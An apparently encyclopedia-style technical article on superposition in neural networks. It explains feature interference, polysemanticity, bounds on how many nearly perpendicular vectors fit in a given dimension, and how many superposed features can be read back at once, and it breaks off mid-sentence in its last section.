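# Superposition: storing more tokens or features than a vector has dimensions

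## Features, directions and interference

A neural network uses superposition when it stores features along overlapping directions of a vector in a way that lets a later computation read them back. It usually stores more features than the vector has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up part of the others, which researchers call interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), though they point out that it is older than their paper and close to compressed sensing, which mathematicians had long studied. The idea now underlies much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

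### Tokens, vectors and dot products

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It represents each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. A tiny embedding might be (0.2, −1.3, 0.7). Layer by layer, the model turns the embeddings of a passage into new vectors, called hidden vectors. A vector's dimension, d, is the number of coordinates it has. For a layer of a network, this is also called the width.

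Much of what a model does with a hidden vector is take dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. For unit vectors, which have length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors with a dot product of 0 are called orthogonal.

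Two other operations come up throughout. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so (0.8, −0.3) becomes (0.8, 0). Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In its last step, a language model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden vector and that token's output vector, then applies softmax to the scores to predict the next token.

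A plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third vector (a, b) has dot product a with the first and b with the second. It is perpendicular to both only if a and b are zero, and the zero vector has no direction. The same argument works in d dimensions. If d mutually perpendicular unit vectors are the axes, the coordinates of any other vector are its dot products with them. A vector perpendicular to all of them is therefore zero, so d dimensions hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

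Vocabularies far exceed that limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models, lists a vocabulary of 128K tokens. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has a width of 4,096, or about 31 tokens per dimension, and the larger, V4-Pro, has a width of 7,168, or about 18 tokens per dimension. The Qwen team at Alibaba lists 248,320 token embeddings (a padded count) and a width of 8,192 for the open model it released in August 2026, or about 30 embeddings per dimension. The embeddings in each of these models cannot all be perpendicular to one another, but they can be nearly perpendicular, and a space of d dimensions has room for many more than d nearly perpendicular directions.

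### The hidden vector as a sum of directions

A token embedding stands for one token. A hidden vector further up in the model has to carry many facts about the passage at once: its language, its topic, whether a quotation is still open. The usual account of how it does so is additive. Every feature has a direction of its own, and the hidden vector h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

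h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its value on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The best-known example comes from word embeddings. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each correspond to a direction.

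Elhage and colleagues stress that only this last step is linear. The computation that works out from the words that a passage is in French can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because the claim is only about how the network then stores the answer. They also found "feature" hard to define. They considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. A neuron here is a single coordinate of a layer that applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately.

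Most features are irrelevant to most inputs. For example, a bread recipe does not activate the features for chess openings or contract law. This property is called sparsity, and it means that only a small number, k, of the n possible features are nonzero on any one input.

### Reading one feature

The simplest way to estimate the value of feature 1 is to take the dot product of the hidden vector with w₁. If the directions have unit length, then w₁ · w₁ = 1, and substituting the sum for h gives

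w₁ · h = f₁ + (w₁ · w₂) f₂ + (w₁ · w₃) f₃ + … + (w₁ · wₙ) fₙ

The first term is the signal. The remaining terms are cross-talk, and their sum is the interference. Each cross-talk term is the overlap between two directions multiplied by the value of the other feature, so it is zero if the directions are perpendicular or the other feature is inactive. Sparsity matters so much because the overlaps are fixed once training ends, but only the k features active on a given input can contribute to the interference.

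The unit vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.1, 0.995) have a dot product of 0.1, so the angle between them is about 84 degrees.

| f₁ | f₂ | Hidden vector | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.1, 0.995) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 5 | (0.5, 4.975) | 0.5 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the absent feature leaves a faint trace of 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 from each readout and then applying a ReLU removes this trace, but also shrinks the true value from 1 to 0.8. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies this shrinkage as the drawback of suppressing interference with a nonlinear step. The method fails in the last row, where feature 2 is strong and leaves a trace of 0.5 on feature 1, of which 0.3 remains after the subtraction.

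One could also read along a different direction, v₁ = (1, −0.1005). Its dot product with w₁ is still 1 and its dot product with w₂ is zero, so the cross-talk vanishes. This works because there are only two features in two dimensions. It cannot work for every feature at once if n exceeds d. Error-free linear readout on every possible input would require the n-by-n table of dot products between readout directions and feature directions to have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank n, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, but a table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. Better readout directions can reduce the interference, by an amount that depends on which features tend to occur together, but they cannot eliminate it.

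### Two conditions for superposition

Elhage and colleagues use the word loosely, for any case of more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave a stricter definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Overlap. The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
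2. Recoverability. A single decoder, meaning any procedure that computes feature values from the hidden vector, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε.

R² measures how well the decoder recovers a feature. It is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery gives an R² of 1, and always guessing the feature's average gives 0. The second condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature. Because R² averages the error over inputs, a decoder can meet this condition despite large errors on rare inputs.

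If features overlap and cannot be recovered, information is lost. For example, if two unrelated features had the same direction, the hidden vector would contain only the sum of their values, and no decoder could separate them. Having more features than dimensions forces at least one pair to overlap, but it does not guarantee that every feature overlaps another or that the features can be recovered. A set of d or fewer features can also have overlapping directions and still be recoverable.

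Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and let each feature independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second, which is correct whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, and the decoder returns 0 for both. This happens with probability p², which gives an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature. At p = 0.01, the decoder fails on one input in ten thousand, and R² is about 0.99. The best linear decoder has an R² of only one half, however rare the features are, because each feature contributes half of the variance of h.

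Whether features count as recoverable therefore depends on which decoders are allowed. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder meets the tolerance, and non-linear if only some other decoder does. The difference matters in practice because researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. In the one-dimensional case, a linear probe would score poorly on a feature that a non-linear decoder could read almost perfectly.

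Prieto and colleagues also object to treating all interference as noise. They trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and then to rebuild the record from the compressed vector. The words "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the network gave them overlapping directions. The presence of "December" then raised the readout for "Christmas", which was usually correct. This interference helps as long as new text has the same correlations as the training text. In a passage about December cricket in Australia that doesn't mention Christmas, it would wrongly raise the readout for "Christmas".

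### Polysemantic neurons

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which researchers directly observe when a neuron responds to several unrelated features. Many neurons do this. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, because a layer that holds more features than it has neurons must have some neurons that serve several features.

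But neurons can mix features even when the features' directions don't overlap. Suppose two features lie along the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If the features have the values 3 and 2, the hidden vector is about (0.71, 3.54), and its dot products with the two directions recover 3 and 2 with no cross-talk. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to explain that the definition refers to directions because rotating the coordinate system changes what each neuron responds to but not the dot products between directions.

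In some parts of a network, the coordinate axes have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that applying any invertible linear map to the word embeddings, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will. The essay gives the example of a network with four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. Anyone who tested these neurons on x and y separately would call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two input features.

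If a layer 10,000 neurons wide represents ten features along perpendicular directions, some rotation will give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for a million features, because the layer has only 10,000 axes, so a researcher trying to untangle them needs a different tool.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a hidden vector is approximately a sum of feature directions. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is an empirical claim about trained networks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides it into two claims: that networks represent features linearly, and that later layers can read them linearly. In the one-dimensional example above, the features are represented linearly but can't be read linearly.

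Elhage and colleagues argue for the hypothesis on the grounds that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, which makes directions a convenient format for later layers to use. Experiments also give it considerable support, provided they test for the right feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the example of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in the model's hidden vectors reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent.

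Other findings contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a linear direction. Lee and colleagues list models that arrange days of the week and months of the year in a circle, and a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in something like the layers of an onion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for current language model architectures, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Hardly any result could refute the weak form, which holds that some features are linear directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. In two of the models they cover, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together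 in text, but none of the relation between companies and their chief executives.

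## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with d, even when the directions are chosen at random. The coherence μ of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute dot product between two different vectors in the set. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in d dimensions is the size n of the largest set whose coherence stays below some limit ε.

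### Two random vectors

Suppose two unit vectors point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions. Rotating both together doesn't change their dot product, so we can rotate the pair until the first vector lies along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026), a paper on communication complexity, uses this simplification to bound the size of the dot product. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The dot product therefore has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1/√d, and it averages 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, so two random vectors are typically within about one degree of perpendicular.

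In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) drew 1,000 random vectors in each of several dimensions and plotted their dot products. The dot products ranged from −1 to 1 in two dimensions but formed a narrow peak around zero in 1,024 dimensions.

To work out how many vectors fit, we need to know the typical size of a dot product and also how rare unusually large ones are, because n vectors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and every pair must be nearly perpendicular. The calculation is easiest for vectors whose coordinates are each +1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign chosen by a coin flip. Every such vector has length 1. The dot product of two of them is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so it is large only if one sign greatly outnumbers the other.

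The blog post Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* goes through the steps. Let Z₁, …, Z_d be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The dot product exceeds ε when their sum exceeds dε. For any λ > 0,

Pr(Z₁ + … + Z_d > dε) ≤ E[exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Z_d))] / exp(λdε) = (cosh λ)^d / exp(λdε)

The inequality is Markov's: a positive quantity can exceed t times its average at most a fraction 1/t of the time. Since cosh λ is at most exp(λ²/2), the right-hand side is at most exp(d(λ²/2 − λε)). This is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−dε²/2). Large negative sums are equally rare, so for two random sign vectors u and v

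Pr(|u · v| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

This is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, and *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) uses it in this form to construct nearly perpendicular vectors.

### From one pair to a whole set

The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the events are related. Applied to all the pairs, it gives

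Pr(some pair overlaps by more than ε) ≤ n(n − 1)/2 × 2 exp(−dε²/2) < n² exp(−dε²/2)

The last expression is at most 1 if n is at most exp(dε²/4). The probability of failure is then less than 1, so at least one choice of signs gives n nearly perpendicular directions.

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 4,096 × 0.01/4 = 10.24, which gives about 28,000 vectors. Doubling ε to 0.2 multiplies the exponent by four and gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the dimension instead squares the count, so 8,192 dimensions fit about 780 million vectors at ε = 0.1. The formula is useless for small ε. At ε = 0.05 it gives only 13 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, although the 4,096 axes are already exactly perpendicular. It gives more than 4,096 only when ε is above about 0.09.

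The argument proves that a good set exists, but not that a random draw will usually be good. Lowering the bound on the chance of failure to 1 percent requires an n ten times smaller, 2,800. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) states the same lemma with even more conservative constants, which keep the chance of failure below 1/(8n) but guarantee only 461 vectors in this example.

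In practice, random vectors do better than these guarantees. An overlap of 0.1 is 6.4 times the typical size. Under a normal approximation to the dot product, a pair reaches that level with probability 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. A draw of 28,000 vectors has 392 million pairs, so the approximation gives an expected number of about 0.06 pairs with an overlap of 0.1 or more, and most draws would have none.

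### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic have cited the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as the reason why so many directions fit. Longest path search accepted the conclusion but did not see how it follows from the lemma, which is about something else: preserving the distances among points that one already has. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, state it as follows, with the letters changed to match those used here. Let X be any set of n points in N-dimensional space, and let ε be any number between 0 and 1/2. Then there is a map f from X into d-dimensional space, for some d = O(ε⁻² log n), such that for all x and y in X

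(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The notation O(ε⁻² log n) means at most a constant times (log n)/ε². This bound doesn't depend on the original dimension N, so it is the same for a million points in a billion dimensions as for a million points in a million dimensions. The map can also be linear, and a random projection works.

The missing link is to apply the lemma to one-hot vectors, as Luisto does. A one-hot vector has a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Take the n one-hot vectors in n dimensions together with the origin, and let f be linear, so that it leaves the origin in place. Each one-hot vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so its image has a squared length between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Two different one-hot vectors have a squared distance of 2, so their images a and b have a squared distance between 2(1 − ε) and 2(1 + ε). The dot product follows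 from the identity

a · b = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖²)/2

The dot product of two images is at most ((1 + ε) + (1 + ε) − 2(1 − ε))/2 = 2ε and at least −2ε. Rescaling the images to unit length can raise its magnitude to at most 2ε/(1 − ε). The lemma therefore maps n perpendicular vectors in n dimensions to n nearly perpendicular ones in about (log n)/ε² dimensions, so d dimensions can hold a number of nearly perpendicular vectors that is exponential in dε².

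The lemma gives poor constants for packing because it covers every possible set of n points, while packing needs only one convenient set. Using a common version in which d must exceed 8 ln(n)/ε², Luisto finds that the lemma guarantees 13 vectors in 768 dimensions at ε = 1/6, which permits overlaps of up to 0.4. The direct argument with random signs guarantees about 2 × 10¹³ vectors for the same dimension and overlap limit. The lemma guarantees only two vectors in 4,096 dimensions when overlaps can be at most 0.1.

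### A guarantee, not a ceiling

The lemma gives a number of dimensions that is sufficient to fit a set of nearly perpendicular vectors. It does not rule out fitting the same vectors into fewer dimensions, or more vectors into the same number of dimensions, and explicit constructions do so. *Representational Capacity* (2026), a paper on language models, derives an exponential count from the lemma and describes it as a bound on how many nearly perpendicular vectors a random projection can produce, but the lemma does not establish a maximum.

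One way to construct nearly perpendicular vectors comes from Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers use to correct errors in stored or transmitted data. It suits 4,096 dimensions because 4,096 = 64 × 64, and there is a finite number system with 64 elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The construction splits the 4,096 coordinates into 64 blocks, one for each element x, with 64 positions in each block. Each polynomial p over this number system gives a vector with 1/8 at position p(x) of every block x and 0 everywhere else. The vector has 64 entries of 1/8, so its length is 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most t agree at no more than t points, so their vectors have a dot product of at most t/64.

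There are 64^(t+1) such polynomials. With t = 2, this gives 262,144 vectors with overlaps of at most 0.031. With t = 6, it gives about 4.4 trillion vectors with overlaps of at most 0.094. The guarantee for random signs at that limit covers fewer than 10,000 vectors. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, point out that once ε is small enough compared with n, codes of this kind need fewer dimensions than the lemma does, by more than a constant factor.

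The titles of both papers call the lemma optimal because it can't be substantially improved for some sets of points. Larsen and Nelson proved in 2016 that some sets of n points cannot be mapped into fewer than a constant times ε⁻² log(ε²n) dimensions while keeping their distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε, even if the map is non-linear. The result covers nearly all values of ε for which the question is interesting. The proof needed a different set of points because nearly perpendicular vectors can fit into fewer dimensions.

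Their points are the origin, the axes, and many vectors that each combine s = 1/(256ε²) of the axes with equal weight, scaled to unit length. Such a combination has a dot product of 1/√s = 16ε with each axis it contains and 0 with every other axis. A map that satisfies the lemma changes these dot products by at most 4ε, so the axes in each combination can still be identified from the images. There are so many possible lists of combinations that a space with too few dimensions could not keep them all distinct. The lemma is therefore optimal for arbitrary points, but the difficulty comes from the sums of axes, and the axes alone (the one-hot vectors) are an easier case.

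Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved Larsen and Nelson's conjecture that, up to a constant factor, the number of dimensions that suffices for every set of n points in N dimensions is the smallest of N, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². A linear map achieves this bound. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the proof's central construction after Jain gave it a reformulation of the problem and pointers to related work.

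### The Welch bound

A real ceiling on packing has to apply to every arrangement of vectors, however clever. The simplest one follows from the rank argument that rules out error-free linear readout. Arrange the dot products of n unit vectors in an n-by-n table G, called the Gram matrix, with n > d. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and its rank is at most d. The proof has four steps:

1. Because G has rank at most d, at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is n.
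2. If at most d numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is at least n²/d, which they reach when all d are equal to n/d.
3. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared overlaps add up to at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d.
4. There are n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one.

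This gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

Step 2 holds with equality if the d nonzero eigenvalues are all the same. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame. Its vectors are spread evenly enough that the projections of any vector x onto them add up to (n/d)x. Step 4 holds with equality if all the overlaps have the same absolute value. A set that meets both conditions is an equiangular tight frame, and only these sets reach the Welch bound.

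Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Every overlap is 1/2 in absolute value, which equals the bound for n = 3 and d = 2. Five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon meet only the first condition. Shi and colleagues calculate that the squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the minimum for five unit vectors in a plane. But neighbouring vectors overlap by 0.31 and the others by 0.81, so the largest overlap exceeds the Welch bound of 0.61.

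Five vectors in a plane cannot reach that 0.61, because equiangular tight frames exist only for some combinations of n and d. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) gives a limit of d² vectors if the coordinates are complex numbers. For real coordinates the limit is d(d + 1)/2, which is three in a plane. For many sizes below these limits, no one knows whether such a frame exists. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) surveys every construction then known and tabulates the results for small dimensions.

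### Ceilings above 1/√d

The Welch bound is strictest for overlaps smaller than 1/√d. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, writes it as a bound on rank, d ≥ n/(1 + (n − 1)ε²). If every overlap is at most half the typical random size, so that ε = 1/(2√d), then n must be less than 4d/3, which allows at most 5,461 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Relaxing the limit to 1/√d, or 1/64, makes room for at least 8,192 vectors. These are the 4,096 axes and the rows of a Hadamard matrix scaled to unit length. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular.

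Above 1/√d, the Welch bound no longer limits n at all, because its right-hand side never exceeds 1/√d however many vectors there are. Alon gets further by raising every entry of G to a power p. The diagonal entries remain 1, while the overlaps shrink from ε to ε^p. The price is a higher rank. The pth power of a dot product is itself a dot product, between vectors that list all products of p coordinates, and there are C(d + p − 1, p) different products of this kind, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Applying the same eigenvalue argument to the new matrix, or to a suitable part of it, Alon showed that for ε between 1/√n and 1/2,

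d ≥ c log n/(ε² log(1/ε))

where c is a positive constant. Solved for n, this caps the number of vectors at the exponential of a constant times dε² log(1/ε). Random signs already achieve exp(dε²/4), so the two exponents differ by a constant and a factor of log(1/ε). The Reed–Solomon vectors show that for small ε this gap isn't just a weakness in the proof of the ceiling, because better sets than random ones do exist.

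Luisto used area to bound how many non-overlapping caps fit on a sphere, which gives an upper bound of about 10⁷¹¹ vectors for d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. The same method allows about 10⁶¹⁸ exactly perpendicular vectors, although the true maximum is 4,096. Raising G to the power p = 110, the best choice for this case, lowers the first bound to about 10²²⁰. That is still far more than anyone needs, and far more than the trillions that the polynomial construction supplies.

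Coding theorists have sharper methods for spherical codes, which are sets of unit vectors with a cap on their dot products. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, exponentially improved the upper bounds on their size. Laarhoven (2026), in *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving*, gives the new figures for dot products of up to 1/2. When the dimension d is large, the 1978 bound allowed about 2^(0.4009d) vectors, and the new one allows about 2^(0.3966d). Laarhoven's figures do not cover nearly perpendicular vectors, though, because a dot product of 1/2 allows vectors to be only 60 degrees apart.

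### 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions

A model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have about eight tokens per dimension, fewer than the models described earlier. Its token embeddings would form about 512 million pairs.

| Overlap among 32,000 unit vectors, d = 4,096 | Size |
|---|---|
| Welch bound: the largest overlap is at least | 0.015 |
| Typical overlap of two random vectors | 0.016 |
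| Largest overlap in the polynomial construction with t = 2 | at most 0.031 |
| Largest overlap among random vectors | about 0.094 |

Among 512 million random pairs, one on average should have an overlap above 0.094. That is six times the typical overlap because there are so many pairs.

The first two rows are close because the proof of the Welch bound limits the average squared overlap, and random vectors are almost as good as possible on that measure. Their squared overlaps average 1/d, about 15 percent more than the minimum for this n and d. They do much worse on the largest overlap, which a careful arrangement can cut to a third or less. Such an arrangement is more useful when the task is to tell tokens apart, because confusion between tokens depends on the pairs that overlap most. When many features disturb a readout at once, the error depends more on the average overlap.

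These counts all concern pairs of vectors, but a hidden vector is a sum of several directions, and small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that one can recover what went into the sum. The three vectors at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use them for red, green and blue, and represent a colour by adding them in the right proportions. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, then has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue.

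## Reading several stored items at once

The dark red and the salmon pink have the same vector only because the salmon contains all three primaries. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that every colour has its own vector in the plane if colours can mix at most two primaries. The primaries' directions are the same in both cases, so whether a decoder can recover the features depends much more on k, the number active at once, than on n, the number stored.

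### Two small cases

Take again the two features with opposite directions in one dimension, where h = f₁ − f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Linear readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The ReLU works on the middle two rows because the cross-talk there is negative. No decoder could work on the last row, because h is the same as when both features are absent. Unequal values also cause errors. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 2, then h = 1, which decodes as feature 1 alone with a value of 1. The features must also never be negative, because f₂ = −1 would produce the same h as f₁ = 1.

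An alternative is to use the one dimension for feature 1 and always report 0 for feature 2. If each feature is again active with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate that the expected squared error is p for this alternative and 2p² for the opposite pair. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension makes the error fifty times smaller.

The three directions at 120 degrees are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

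| Active features | Hidden vector | Linear readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value. When two features are equally active, it identifies both but halves their values. When they are unequally active, it can miss the weaker one. For example, values of 1 and 0.4 for features 1 and 2 give readouts of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets feature 2's negative readout to zero.

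A decoder that assumes at most two active features can subtract the smallest readout from all three and multiply the results by 2/3, which here gives the correct values of 1, 0.4 and 0. This works because the three directions add up to zero. Raising or lowering all three features by the same amount leaves h unchanged, and only one of the resulting combinations has a smallest value of zero.

If all three features are equally active, h is zero and every decoder fails. If each feature independently equals 1 with probability p, this happens with probability p³, compared with p² for the opposite pair.

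### Cross-talk from k features

With many features and dimensions, exact cancellation is rare, and the usual problem is that small overlaps add up. Suppose k features have the value 1 and the rest are 0. The readout of an inactive feature is then the sum of its k overlaps with the active ones. For random directions, each overlap averages 0 and has a mean square of 1/d. The overlaps are independent, so their mean squares sum to k/d, and the typical cross-talk is √(k/d). If the active features have different values, the sum of their squares replaces k. One feature with a value of 10 therefore disturbs the others as much as a hundred features with a value of 1.

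In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and the largest possible size, μ, which makes the cross-talk kμ.

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions and k = 100 active, the typical cross-talk is 10/64, or about 0.156. If a decoder reports a feature as active when its readout exceeds one half, its threshold is 3.2 times the typical cross-talk. Under a normal approximation, an inactive feature's readout exceeds this threshold with probability 0.00069. With 999,900 inactive features, the decoder wrongly reports about 690 as active, compared with the 100 that really are.

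The number of false alarms rises steeply with k. At k = 45, the typical cross-talk is about 0.105 and the expected number of false alarms is 0.9. At k = 46 the expected number is above 1, and at k = 90 it is about 370. Storing more features has a much smaller effect. With a billion features instead of a million, the expected number stays below 1 up to k = 28. This is because n only multiplies the number of chances for a false alarm, while k changes the size of the noise, and the probability of a false alarm falls roughly exponentially as d/k grows.

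Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. At k = 100, a threshold of 0.5 almost never misses an active feature, while raising it to 0.7 cuts the false alarms to about four but misses about three of the hundred active features. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) analysed this trade-off in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* by treating cross-talk as Gaussian noise. The figures here use the same approximation.

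Their paper belongs to a line of research older than the study of superposition in language models. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, stored several pairs of items in one vector by combining each pair's two vectors and adding the results. Plate noted that retrieved items become noisier as more pairs are stored. Researchers in hyperdimensional computing, also known as vector symbolic architectures, give each symbol a random high-dimensional vector and represent a set of symbols by the sum of their vectors. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists work by Plate from 1994 among the early results on how many items such a sum can hold.

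### Every set or almost every set

The limit of 45 applies to a typical set of active features, and a guarantee for every possible set is much harder to obtain. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) proves that a threshold of one half makes no mistakes on any set of up to k items if μ is below 1/(2k). The cross-talk then stays below one half, so the readout is above the threshold for every active item and below it for every inactive one.

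A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a largest overlap of about 0.11, so this condition holds only up to k = 4. The 16.8 million Reed–Solomon vectors built from polynomials of degree at most 3 have overlaps of at most 3/64, so the condition holds up to k = 10. For this many features, the Welch bound keeps the largest overlap μ close to 1/64 or above, so no arrangement can meet the condition beyond k = 32.

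The condition is somewhat pessimistic because it treats every overlap as if it were the largest. But some small sets do cause errors. Among a million random directions, the eight that overlap most with a given feature are typically enough to push its readout above one half. A set of 45 chosen independently of the directions will rarely contain such a group.

Thomas and colleagues showed that, for random directions, O(k² log n) dimensions are enough for every set of k items to work, while O(k log n) are enough for any given set to work with high probability. They note that Plate and others had already derived the linear dependence on k using the central limit theorem.

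In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) reached a similar result using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. They write a set as a long vector with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everything else. The sum of the members' random vectors is then a random projection of this long vector, and the dot product of two such sums estimates how many members the two sets share. Rounding the estimate to the nearest integer gives the exact number with high probability if d is at least a constant times the product of the two set sizes times a logarithmic factor. Testing for one item is the same as comparing the set with a set of size one, so the product is k. Finding the exact overlap of two sets of 100 items takes about a hundred times as many dimensions as testing whether one of them contains a given item.

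The hyperdimensional analyses mostly treat items as present or absent. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a paper from September 2026, extended the guarantee for a given set to features with any values between −1 and 1, and to hidden vectors with added noise. Without noise, all n readouts are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

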